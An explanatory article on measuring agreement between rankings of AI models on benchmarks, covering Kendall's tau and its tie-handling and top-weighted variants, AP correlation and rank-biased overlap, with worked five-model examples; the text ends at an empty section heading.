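# Comparing rankings of AI models with Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap, especially when only a few models are ranked

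## Why and how two rankings of AI models are compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Researchers rank AI models by their scores on it. Two benchmarks often put the same models in different orders, as do two judges marking the same answers and sometimes two runs of the same test. Researchers usually summarize how well two rankings agree in one number. Kendall's tau, which dates from 1938, is based on the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order. *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top. Both measures are easy to compute but harder to interpret, especially when the rankings contain only five or so models.

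### From scores to ranks

An evaluator ranks models by averaging each model's scores over all the tasks and sorting the averages. The usual reason for sorting is that different tests use different numerical scales, so their raw scores can't be compared directly, but places such as first and third can (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*).

A real case shows the price. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave thirteen models 413 legal research questions that practising attorneys had written. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion on the marking sheet and its citations checked out. A second score gave partial credit. These are the top five:

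| Rank | Model | Fully correct (%) | Lead over the next model (points) | Partial credit (%) | Rank by partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 ± 2.4 | 2.9 | 85.4 | 2 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 40.0 ± 2.4 | 1.5 | 83.4 | 3 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 ± 2.4 | 7.3 | 85.6 | 1 |
| 4 | GLM-5.2 | 31.2 ± 2.3 | 0.4 | 82.7 | 5 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8 ± 2.3 | 1.0 | 83.2 | 4 |

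The gap between third and fourth place is 7.3 points and the gap between fourth and fifth is 0.4, but in the ranking each is one place. The ranking also omits the standard error (the figure after ±), which is roughly how far a score would typically move if the evaluators drew another 413 questions of the same kind. Without it, readers can't see that the 0.4-point lead is only about a sixth of a standard error. Each model answered each question only once, so the standard errors leave out variation between runs. The last column allows a small ranking comparison, because all five models change rank when the same answers are marked more leniently.

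Because a ranking leaves out the scores, two tests can also produce the same ranking while giving different estimates of how good the models are. *EvalBuilder* (2026) notes that a benchmark can keep the order while it shifts or compresses every score.

Neuhof and Benjamini distinguish observed ranks, which come from the measured scores, from true ranks, which would come from scores free of noise. The two can differ widely. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and estimated how much each model's rank could change due to chance in the choice of tasks. The two models tied at places 9 and 10 could each plausibly belong anywhere from 5th to 21st. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studied leaderboards of ten models with an AI model as the judge, and could not reliably tell which model was better in four to six of the nine pairs of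 neighbours.

The problem persists with newer models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of 100 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second, 3.6 points behind. Opus did better on 53 tasks and Astra on 41, but the 95% interval for Opus's lead runs from -1.4 to +9.7, so the data don't establish which model is better.

A leaderboard can order most of its models reliably. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested all 36 pairs among its nine models and found 34 of the gaps statistically reliable; the two exceptions were between models ranked next to each other. How much one can trust an order depends on how close the models' scores are, how many tasks they face, and how they are compared. Two models may differ reliably even if their error ranges overlap, because they answered the same questions and an evaluator can compare them question by question. *English Word Sense Disambiguation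 in 2026* (2026), a study of systems that pick the right meaning of an ambiguous word, notes that such a paired test can order two systems whose separate ranges overlap a good deal. The ± figures in the legal table therefore probably make the order look somewhat less reliable than it is.

Some leaderboards now show the uncertainty next to the rank. Since late 2025, Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, has given every model a unique "raw rank" and a "rank spread". The spread is the best and worst places the model could hold given the error ranges of all the scores. Most comparisons of two rankings use only the equivalent of the raw rank.

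### What people want from the comparison

Researchers often compare rankings to check a benchmark against similar ones. *Benchmark^2* (2026) rates each benchmark by its average Kendall's tau with others in the same field, on the grounds that tests of similar abilities should order models similarly. A low average is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show which benchmark is at fault. A high average would also result if all the benchmarks shared the same flaw.

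Researchers also compare rankings to check whether an AI model can replace human judges, who are slow and expensive. They have the model judge the same answers and see how closely its ranking matches the human one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons that people had already voted on, then ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. Some judges' rankings were close to the human ranking, and one was very different.

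Researchers also look for smaller tests because full ones are expensive to run. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares cut-down versions of document-search benchmarks with the full ones, and *EvalBuilder* tests whether a benchmark built by an AI model ranks models in the same order as the original. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) explains that ranks suit this purpose because they show how well a shortened test compares models with one another, regardless of the raw scores.

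Developers of new models have a similar problem when they train small models on several candidate collections of text and hope that the collection that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measure how often such comparisons hold with "decision accuracy", the share of pairs of collections that rank in the same order at both scales. They found that decision accuracy tends to be higher on benchmarks where the spread between models is large relative to the noise.

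### Similarity, chance and repetition

In all of these cases, people often use a single agreement figure to judge how similar the two orders are, whether they are more similar than chance would make them, and whether the order would hold if the test were repeated. The answer to one of these questions can be good while the answer to another is poor.

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) compares two rankings of the same twelve models. One is based on how well they forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres, and the other on how well they forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made. The paper uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is calculated from differences in rank and, like Kendall's tau, equals 1 when the two orders are identical.

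The similarity between the two lists was 0.92. This number only describes those lists, so it can be reported without statistical inference, just as a count of matching items can.

To test whether the match could be due to chance, they shuffled the models' scores on the real changes 10,000 times and counted how often a shuffle matched the simulated ranking at least as well as the real scores did. This gave a p-value of 0.0002. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For two rankings, the statistical model is usually that one of them is a random shuffle. If the lists are short enough to go through every possible order, the p-value can be calculated exactly, without sampling, as the share of all orders that agree with the reference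 ranking at least as well as the observed one does.

A p-value of 0.0002 means that if two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce agreement at least this strong 0.02% of the time. It is not the probability that chance produced the agreement, and it does not measure how strong the agreement is. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that a tiny effect can give a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and that a large effect can give an unimpressive one if the sample is small. Five models are a very small sample, so a large p-value from comparing two rankings of them is weak evidence that the rankings are unrelated.

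A small p-value is also weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because it only counts against the two rankings being unrelated. Hardly anyone believes that two programming benchmarks rank models in unrelated ways, since a strong model will beat a weak one on nearly any test.

To estimate how much the correlation would vary if the study were repeated, Siddiqui and Perera drew 2,000 new samples from their 33 real changes and recomputed it each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.50 to 0.92, a wide range for an agreement that looked nearly perfect. They treated the simulated ranking as exact, so the full uncertainty is probably larger. The places of individual models were even less certain. Claude Sonnet came second on the simulated changes and fifth on the real ones, where the models in places four to eight scored so closely that small differences reorder them.

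How closely a benchmark's ranking agrees with a repeat of itself depends on what the repeat changes. *BenchBrowser* (2026) draws two separate samples of questions from the same benchmark, ranks the models on each and compares the orders. The result is a useful yardstick, because nobody should expect a different test of that size to agree with the benchmark much better than the benchmark agrees with itself. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) instead changes the test's settings to others that are equally defensible. Among twelve models, a typical change of settings reversed the order of about 29% of the pairs. A ranking that changes little with new questions may still change a lot with new settings, or vice versa.

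An agreement figure does not show why two rankings differ. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real judges did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that these random errors produced, so with nine systems, tau could not be used to tell whether a judge was consistently biased or made random errors. The difference matters because more verdicts would average out random errors but not a consistent bias.

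### Ties, missing models and the top of the list

Two models tie when a ranking does not put one above the other. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, distinguish two meanings of a tie. The models may really share a place, as two athletes share a silver medal, or one may be better but the test is too coarse or noisy to show which. Statisticians have traditionally interpreted ties in the second way.

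There are several ways to record a tie. Two models tied behind the leader can both get rank 2, or both get 2.5, the average of the places they fill, as in *HAKARI-Bench*. Another option is to break the tie by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order. If both lists use the same rule, the tied models appear in the same order in both for reasons unrelated to quality, and the lists look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano found this inflation when they broke ties between search results by document number.

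A complete ranking contains every model under comparison, while a partial ranking leaves some out. Search engines produce partial rankings because each returns a few documents from a huge collection, and two engines may share only some of them. Webber and colleagues designed RBO for such lists. Model leaderboards can also have gaps. Siddiqui and Perera compared their models with a public leaderboard that listed only eleven of the twelve. But a researcher who runs the same five models on two tests has two complete rankings of the same items, and doesn't need a measure that handles missing ones.

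RBO is also attractive because it is top-weighted, meaning that it penalises a disagreement near the top more than the same disagreement lower down. The argument for this also comes from search. In *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson argued that errors among the high-ranked items often matter more, but that Kendall's tau penalises errors equally wherever they occur. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI models in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. They say that whether to weight the top depends on the goal of the evaluation, for example finding the single best model, ordering the best three or ordering them all. They wanted to identify the leaders with little evaluation effort, so they chose a measure whose weights fall steeply down the ranking.

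### Five models in four orders

The choice is easiest to see with a small example. Suppose a trusted reference ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and three other tests rank the same five:

| Ordering | What changed | Model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | nothing (the reference) | A |
| B A C D E | swap at the top | B |
| A B C E D | swap at the bottom | A |
| E D C B A | reversal | E |

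The reversal is the easy case. Anyone who follows it picks the worst model, and every pair is the wrong way round. (In real work, so complete a disagreement would suggest that somebody had sorted an error rate as if it were a success rate.)

The two swaps are harder to judge. Each exchanges one pair of neighbours and leaves the order of the other nine pairs unchanged, which is the smallest possible change to a ranking without ties. For someone who wants to choose one model and use it, the swap at the bottom is harmless, but the swap at the top means taking B when A was better. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, define "regret" as the accuracy of the best model minus the accuracy of the chosen one. They argue that someone in this position should measure regret directly, because even a comparison confined to the top five can mislead. In one of their examples,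 a selection method agreed better with the true top five on two measures, but a rival method that scored lower on both picked the best model.

Someone testing whether a benchmark orders models properly has no such reason to care about the top. Each benchmark got one pair wrong, and misordering D and E matters as much as misordering A and B. A top-weighted measure would rate the two benchmarks differently for a reason irrelevant to that test.

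The tester might still want to treat the swaps differently because the gaps between the models' scores differ. If the five letters stand for the five legal research models, A and B are 2.9 points apart, and D and E are 0.4 points apart. A second test that reversed D and E would hardly be evidence against either test, while one that reversed A and B would be slightly more surprising. The chooser's regret also depends on these gaps. It is 2.9 points here, but would be close to zero if A and B were as close as D and E. Kendall's tau and RBO in their standard forms ignore the gaps because they use only the order of the models.

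## Kendall's tau and its top-weighted versions

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two complete rankings one pair of models at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, n models and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Each of the n models pairs with n − 1 others, and halving n(n − 1) avoids counting every pair twice. Five models make 10 pairs. If the two orders are identical, all 10 are concordant and tau is 1. If one order is the reverse of the other, all 10 are discordant and tau is −1.

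In the running example, swapping the top two models (B A C D E) or the bottom two (A B C E D) leaves nine concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 in both cases.

The top five models in the legal research benchmark are labeled A to E here, in order of their fully correct answers. By partial credit, their order is C, A, B, E, D. Three pairs are discordant (A and C, B and C, D and E) and the other seven are concordant, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Most pairs keep their order because most of the movement comes from C, which rises from third to first and pushes A and B down one place each.

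### Tau as a share of pairs

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so tau is 1 minus twice the share of discordant pairs. Yilmaz and colleagues express this in terms of picking a pair at random. If p is the probability that both rankings have the pair in the same order, then τ = 2p − 1.

A tau of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of the pairs agree, and a tau of 0 means that half of them do. The legal models' tau of 0.4 means that 70% agree. The share of agreeing pairs is higher than tau whenever agreement is less than perfect, so it's worth checking which of the two a paper reports. The decision accuracy that Heineman and colleagues use is a share of pairs, so 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. When researchers varied the test settings for twelve models, a typical change reversed about 29% of the pairs, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.42.

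### How far one swap moves tau

An adjacent swap lowers C by one and raises D by one, so it costs 2 divided by the number of pairs, or 4/(n(n − 1)). The cost shrinks quickly as the list grows:

| Models | Pairs | Cost of one adjacent swap | Most discordant pairs possible with tau at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.030 | 3 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 42 | 861 | 0.0023 | 43 |

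With five models and no ties, tau can take only 11 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If a paper reports a value such as 0.75 or 0.9 for five models, the rankings had ties, the value is an average over several comparisons, or it is wrong.

The number of discordant pairs is also the smallest number of adjacent swaps that turns one order into the other. With five models, a tau of 0.8 means an order is one swap away from the reference, 0.6 means two swaps, and the legal models' 0.4 means three. Four different orders score 0.8, one for each pair of adjacent models in the reference.

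The last column of the table concerns a rule of thumb from research on search engines. Yilmaz and colleagues report that researchers in that field often treat two rankings as effectively equivalent when their tau is 0.9 or more. This threshold doesn't carry over from one list length to another, because two rankings of 42 models can order many pairs differently and still reach 0.9, while with five models a single pair ordered differently lowers tau to 0.8.

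Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) found in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, though, that the average tau need not depend on the length of the list. They had 20 models answer each question from four mathematics competitions 80 times. They then compared rankings from a single attempt per question with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80. On one competition, AIME 2024, the best single-attempt method reached a mean tau of 0.78, so roughly one pair of models in nine was in the wrong order.

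They repeated this with randomly chosen sets of 5, 10 and 15 of the models. The mean on AIME 2024 barely changed (0.77 for sets of five, 0.78 for sets of fifteen), but the standard deviation between sets fell from 0.21 to 0.06. With five models, the choice of which five typically changed the result by about as much as one adjacent swap does. Part of the drop in standard deviation occurs because sets of fifteen drawn from the same twenty models overlap heavily.

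### Two ways to count a tie

If the second ranking ties A and B but otherwise matches the reference, nine pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and the tied pair is neither. The numerator of tau is therefore 9. The two common versions of tau use different denominators.

Tau-a keeps all 10 pairs in the denominator and gives 9/10 = 0.9. Tau-b takes the tied pairs out, separately for each ranking:

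τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. The reference ranking has no ties and the second ranking has one tied pair, so tau-b is 9/√(10 × 9) = 0.949.

Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* that tau-a and tau-b suit different comparisons. Tau-a is for comparing a ranking with a true order that has no ties. A tie in the ranking then means that the test failed to separate two models it should have separated, and tau-a measures the test's accuracy. Tau-b is for comparing two observers' rankings when the true order is unknown. If one observer ties models A and B, nobody can tell whether the two observers agree on that pair, so tau-b adjusts for the tie.

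Tau-a is the average tau over every possible way of breaking the ties. Suppose two rankings of five models agree except that one ties A and B while the other puts A above B. Breaking the tie with A above B gives a tau of 1, and breaking it with B above A gives 0.8, so tau-a is 0.9. A test that ties all five models gets a tau-a of 0, the same as random guessing gets on average, while its tau-b is undefined because no pairs remain to compare. If both rankings tie A and B and agree on everything else, tau-b is 1 but tau-a is still 0.9.

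Which version gets reported often depends on the software's default. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, returns tau-b by default and has no separate tau-a, on the grounds that the two are equal when there are no ties. It also offers tau-c, which adjusts for the number of distinct ranks and would give 0.96 here. The same two lists can therefore yield 0.9, 0.949 or 0.96, and readers can't tell which version was used if a paper mentions only "Kendall's tau". All three values stay the same whether the tied models are both recorded at rank 2 or both at rank 2.5, but breaking the tie by an arbitrary rule changes them.

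Neither tau-a nor tau-b handles the case of two models that really are equally good. Urbano and Marrero point out that a test that puts one above the other has then made an error and should lose credit for it. They also discuss calling two systems tied whenever their scores are close. This would be attractive for AI leaderboards, but a ranking with shared places can't always represent the resulting ties, because two models can each be close to a third without being close to each other. With a threshold of 3 points, for example, the legal benchmark's first-place model ties with the second (2.9 points apart), and the second ties with the third (1.5 apart), but the first and third don't tie (4.4 apart).

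### Lists that don't match

Tau requires both lists to contain the same models, because a list that lacks one model of a pair doesn't rank that pair. The simplest fix is to drop every model missing from either list. If a leaderboard lists eleven of a researcher's twelve models, dropping the twelfth still leaves 55 of the 66 pairs.

The loss is much worse with short lists. Two published top fives that share only three models have three pairs in common, so tau can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. Dropping the other models also discards the fact that each top five omits two models from the other. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar adapted tau to such lists by setting penalties for pairs that include a model missing from one or both lists. Yilmaz and colleagues object that the penalties are arbitrary and that all errors within the lists still count equally.

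### The objection that tau ignores position

That last complaint is their main one against tau itself. Their example has eight search systems whose true order is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. One evaluation method ranks them 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, and another ranks them 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Each method gets five of the 28 pairs wrong, so both have a tau of 0.643. But a buyer relying on the first method would choose the fourth-best system, while the second method identifies the best four in the right order.

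The same thing can happen with real data. Yilmaz and colleagues used TREC 8, a round of a long-running public evaluation of search systems, and compared the official ranking with one based on far fewer human judgements of documents. Tau was 0.733 over all the systems, which looks respectable, and 0.955 among the ten worst. Among the ten best it was −0.378, so the ranking based on fewer judgements put more than two thirds of those pairs in the wrong order.

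A second case involves the 0.9 threshold. Other researchers had proposed judging only the documents found by a single human-assisted search, and had cited tau values around 0.9 or higher as support. In one such test, on the TREC 7 systems, tau was 0.954, but the system ranked first by this method was actually eleventh.

These examples show that a ranking can have a high tau and still get the top models wrong, which matters to people who will act on the top of the list. For them, the measures below count pairs as tau does but give more weight to pairs near the top.

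### AP correlation

Yilmaz and colleagues named their replacement after average precision, a standard score for search results that gives most weight to what comes first. Its experiment differs from tau's in one step. Take the ranking under test, pick any model except the first at random, and then pick at random one of the models *above* it. Check whether the reference has the two in the same order. If p′ is the probability that it does, AP correlation is 2p′ − 1. Written out,

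τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, with i running from 2 to n

where C(i) is the number of models above place i that belong above the model in that place.

The weight on the top comes from dividing by i − 1. The model in second place has only one model above it, so a single error makes its share 0. The model in fifth place has four above it, so a single error only lowers its share to 3/4.

In the ranking B A C D E, A is in second place and the only model above it, B, should be below it, so A's share is 0/1. The shares for C, D and E are all 1, so the average of the four is 0.75 and AP correlation is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. For A B C E D, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, the average is 0.9375, and AP correlation is 0.875. The swap at the top therefore lowers AP correlation by 0.5 and the swap at the bottom lowers it by 0.125, while either swap lowers tau by 0.2. In the example with eight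 search systems, AP correlation is 0.24 for the method that scrambled the top half and 0.77 for the one that scrambled the bottom half.

Yilmaz and colleagues prove that AP correlation equals tau on average when errors are spread evenly over the list. It is lower than tau when errors are more common near the top and higher when they are more common near the bottom, so the gap between the two indicates where the errors are. In the TREC 8 comparison, AP correlation was 0.609 and tau was 0.733, whereas a list with the same tau and randomly placed errors had an AP correlation of 0.736.

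The result is about averages, and with five models, individual rankings can break the pattern. In B C D E A, the best model has dropped to last place. Tau is 0.2, since A is on the wrong side of four others. But A is the only model with any models wrongly above it, so its share is 0/4, the other three shares are 1, and AP correlation is 0.5. B A C D E, where A drops only one place, has the same AP correlation. If the other models stay in order, AP correlation is the same however far A falls from first place. E A B C D, where the worst model has jumped to the top, also has a tau of 0.2, but its AP correlation is −0.04.

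This looks odd as a description of how similar two lists are, but it makes some sense for choosing a model. A reader who picks the top-ranked model gets the second-best one from both B A C D E and B C D E A, but the worst one from E A B C D.

AP correlation also depends on which list is the reference. Between the two legal rankings, it is 0.125 if the ranking by fully correct answers is the reference and 0.375 if the ranking by partial credit is. When neither list is more authoritative, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two directions, which gives 0.25 here. The average is 0.23 for both B C D E A and E A B C D, so it no longer distinguishes moving the top model to the bottom from moving the bottom model to the top.

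The original definition did not cover ties, so Urbano and Marrero added counterparts of tau-a and tau-b. Their version for comparing a ranking with a true reference averages over every way of breaking the tie, as tau-a does. A test that ties A and B therefore scores 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5. This tie at the top lowers the score by 0.25, compared with 0.1 for tau-a.

### Weighted tau

A more direct approach is to give every pair a weight and add up weights instead of pairs:

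τ_w = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / (weight of all pairs)

In *A weighted Kendall's tau statistic*, Shieh (1998) proposed a weighted version of tau that can stress either end of the ranking. She concentrated on weights that multiply a number for one model in a pair by a number for the other. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) generalized the idea to rankings with ties and preferred to add the two numbers. He recommends additive hyperbolic weights, where each model's number is 1 divided by its rank, so a pair at ranks r and s has weight 1/r + 1/s.

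For five models, the numbers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which add up to 2.283. Each model belongs to four pairs, so the total weight of all 10 pairs is 4 × 2.283 = 9.133. The pair A and B has weight 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Reversing it moves 1.5 from the concordant total to the discordant total, so weighted tau becomes 1 − 2 × 1.5/9.133 = 0.672. The pair D and E has weight 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, and reversing it gives 1 − 2 × 0.45/9.133 = 0.901.

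If there is no trusted order to supply the ranks that set the weights, Vigna computes the measure twice, once with the ranks from each list, and averages the results. If the lists differ only by swapping two adjacent models, the two results are the same, because those models occupy the same two ranks in both lists. For larger changes, the results can differ considerably.

This table compares the three measures. AP correlation uses A B C D E as the reference ranking, and weighted tau is Vigna's average over both lists.

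| Ordering | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau | AP correlation | Vigna's weighted tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B A C D E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.672 |
| A C B D E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.818 |
| A B D C E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| A B C E D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.901 |
| C A B E D (legal models, partial credit) | 3 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.354 |
| B C D E A | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.106 |
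| E A B C D | 4 | 0.2 | −0.042 | 0.106 |
| E D C B A | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three give −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, because every pair is then discordant and the weights cancel out. Vigna regards this as the basic condition for a correlation index, and rank-biased overlap doesn't meet it.

### Choosing the weights

Vigna wanted weights for nearly the opposite reason from the TREC cases, because tau can hide agreement at the top of two rankings. He ranked about four million pages of the English Wikipedia by how many other pages link to them, and again by PageRank, a score that also takes account of how important the linking pages are. The two top twenties share 18 pages, but tau over all the pages was only 0.75 because the millions of obscure pages fall in a fairly haphazard order. With his weights, it rose to 0.95. Two other rankings had a tau of 0.92 although their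 top twenties shared no pages, and their weighted tau was 0.28.

A ranking of five models has no such tail. The lower places can still affect tau a lot, since swapping D and E lowers it by 0.2, but a list this short doesn't need weighting to reduce noise from millions of unimportant items. Whether to weight the top places more heavily therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

A top-weighted tau still requires a choice of how steeply the weights fall. Vigna tried several rates on the Wikipedia rankings. Plain tau between link counts and PageRank was 0.75, and weights that fall very slowly raised it only to 0.76. Weights that fall with the inverse square of the rank raised it to 1.00, and every other comparison also came to 1.00 except those involving one anomalous ranking. He chose the rate in between because its results matched his impression of the top lists, though he admits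 that a new measure like this is hard to judge.

He has a more principled argument for adding the numbers. If they are multiplied, a pair made up of the first and last models in a long list weighs almost nothing, although confusing the best with the worst is a serious error. In a list of 100 that pair would weigh 0.01 by multiplication and 1.01 by addition. With five models the difference is milder, but the choice still matters:

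| How the pairs are weighted | Swap at the top | Swap at the bottom | Cost at the top as a multiple of cost at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (Kendall's tau) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum of 1/rank (Vigna) | 0.672 | 0.901 | 3.3 |
| AP correlation | 0.5 | 0.875 | 4 |
| Product of 1/rank (Shieh's form) | 0.467 | 0.947 | 10 |
| Sum of 1/rank² | 0.573 | 0.965 | 12.2 |

The same swap of A and B scores anywhere from 0.47 to 0.8, depending on the measure. Yilmaz and colleagues criticized Shieh's measure because the user must set the weights in advance, and they offered AP correlation as a measure with a natural interpretation. It does have one, but comparing each model only with those above it also fixes the weights in advance. Other measures exist, including one that Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023) propose in *Weighting by Tying*. A researcher who tries several and reports the most favourable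 can make agreement look better than it is, so it is best to choose a measure before seeing the rankings.

SciPy's weighted tau uses Vigna's additive weights by default and treats the largest number as the most important item. This is correct for scores, but entering ranks from 1 to 5 without reversing their sign puts the most weight on the worst model. The result is then 0.901 for swapping the top two models and 0.672 for swapping the bottom two. Plain tau is the same with or without the sign reversal, so the mistake is easy to make when switching from plain to weighted tau. The function returns no p-value, but an exact one is easy to compute for five models, which have only 120 possible orders.

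Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether benchmarks rank six reward models in the order of their practical usefulness. Reward models are AI models that score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. In one test of usefulness, each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. Two older benchmarks had the same Spearman's correlation with the resulting order, 0.086, but their weighted tau values were −0.074 and 0.017. Ma and colleagues took the negative value as a sign that the benchmark penalizes the best models.

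With Vigna's weights and six models, swapping third and fourth place lowers tau by 0.095. That is about the whole difference between the two benchmarks, so the difference is weak evidence that one orders the models more usefully than the other. The paper's own benchmark reached 0.341, a lead equal to several such swaps. This is better evidence that it orders the models more usefully, but it still comes from only six models.

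Like plain tau, all of these weighted versions ignore the gaps between the models' scores. For search systems, *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) proposes correlation measures that account for whether score differences are statistically significant.

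## Rank-biased overlap and the persistence parameter

Kendall's tau and its weighted versions need both lists to contain the same items, but two search engines rarely return the same items. Webber and colleagues designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists whose items differ, and they also wanted its value to become steadily more certain as more of each list is seen.

*A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* (2014) explains that people stop reading search results at different points, some because they have found what they need and others because they have run out of patience. No single cut-off therefore suits every reader. Such a list is called indefinite, meaning that the visible part is the start of a list that may go on much further.

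### From overlap to RBO

RBO counts shared items instead of pairs. The overlap at depth d, written X_d, is the number of items that appear in the first d places of both lists. The agreement at depth d is that number as a share of d:

A_d = X_d / d

The order within the first d places doesn't affect the agreement at depth d. If two lists begin with the same two items in opposite orders, their agreement is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at depth 2.

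RBO is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth, from the first place down to infinity:

RBO = Σ (1 − p)p^(d−1) × A_d, with d running from 1 to infinity

The persistence p is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With p = 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, each 80% of the one before. They add up to 1, so RBO is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

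Webber and colleagues based these weights on an imagined reader who works down the two lists side by side, starting at first place. After each place, she continues to the next with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. She therefore stops at depth d with probability (1 − p)p^(d−1), which is the weight in the formula. RBO is the average agreement between the parts of the lists she has read when she stops. Her average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 for p = 0.5, 5 for p = 0.8 and 10 for p = 0.9.

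This reader is a simplification even for web search, because her chance of continuing is the same at every rank, whereas real people often stop because they have found a good result. Someone comparing two rankings of AI models isn't reading down search results, so imagining this reader is less help in choosing p.

Rank-biased overlap can handle infinite lists because its weights shrink with depth. All depths below k together have a weight of p^k, which limits how much the unseen part of a list can affect the score. With p = 0.8, everything below tenth place has a total weight of 0.107.

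### Two meanings of "the weight of the top five"

People who choose p often want to know how much of the score depends on the top of the list. This question has two answers, which can differ widely.

The first d weights sum to 1 − p^d, which is the probability that the reader stops at depth d or earlier. For the top five, this sum is 0.97 with p = 0.5, 0.67 with p = 0.8 and 0.41 with p = 0.9. With p = 0.9, the top five places therefore seem to determine less than half of the score.

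The top five ranks affect the score more than their weights suggest, because an item that both lists place in the top five also counts at every greater depth. *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Chládek, 2025) rewrites RBO as a sum of the amounts that each shared item adds. An item starts to count at the deeper of its two ranks, where both lists first include it. With p = 0.8, an item that starts to count at depth 1 adds 0.402 to the score, although depth 1 itself has a weight of only 0.2. Items that start at depths 2 to 5 add 0.202, 0.122, 0.080 and 0.054.

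These five contributions sum to 0.86. This is the prefix weight that Webber and colleagues define, which credits the top d items with what they add at greater depths:

W(d) = 1 − p^d + (d(1 − p)/p) × [ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ pⁱ/i], with i running from 1 to d

The part before the plus sign is the sum of the first d depth weights. The rest is what the top d items add further down, where they make up d of the first d + 1 items, then d of the first d + 2, and so on. The logarithm appears because p + p²/2 + p³/3 + … adds up to ln(1/(1 − p)), so subtracting the first d terms leaves the terms for greater depths. (Dragnev, in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, prints a version that looks different because it groups the terms at depth d differently, but the two are equal.)

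For d = 5 and p = 0.8, the first part is 0.672 and the rest is 1.25 × (1.609 − 1.459) = 0.189, which makes 0.861. The table gives both weights for several values of p:

| p | Average stopping depth | Top 5: depth weights | Top 5: prefix weight | Top 10: depth weights | Top 10: prefix weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.672 | 0.861 | 0.893 | 0.969 |
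| 0.9 | 10 | 0.410 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.856 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.226 | 0.476 | 0.401 | 0.672 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.275 |

The prefix weight is also the lowest possible RBO for two partly visible lists whose visible parts are identical. If two search engines return the same first five results in the same order, RBO with p = 0.8 is at least 0.861, even if the engines have no further results in common.

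The difference matters when someone chooses p to put a given share of the weight on the top ranks. To put 90% of the weight on the top five, p must be about 0.63 by the depth weights, but about 0.76 by the prefix weight. Readers can't work out p from such a target unless they know which weight it refers to.

### Bounds and extrapolation

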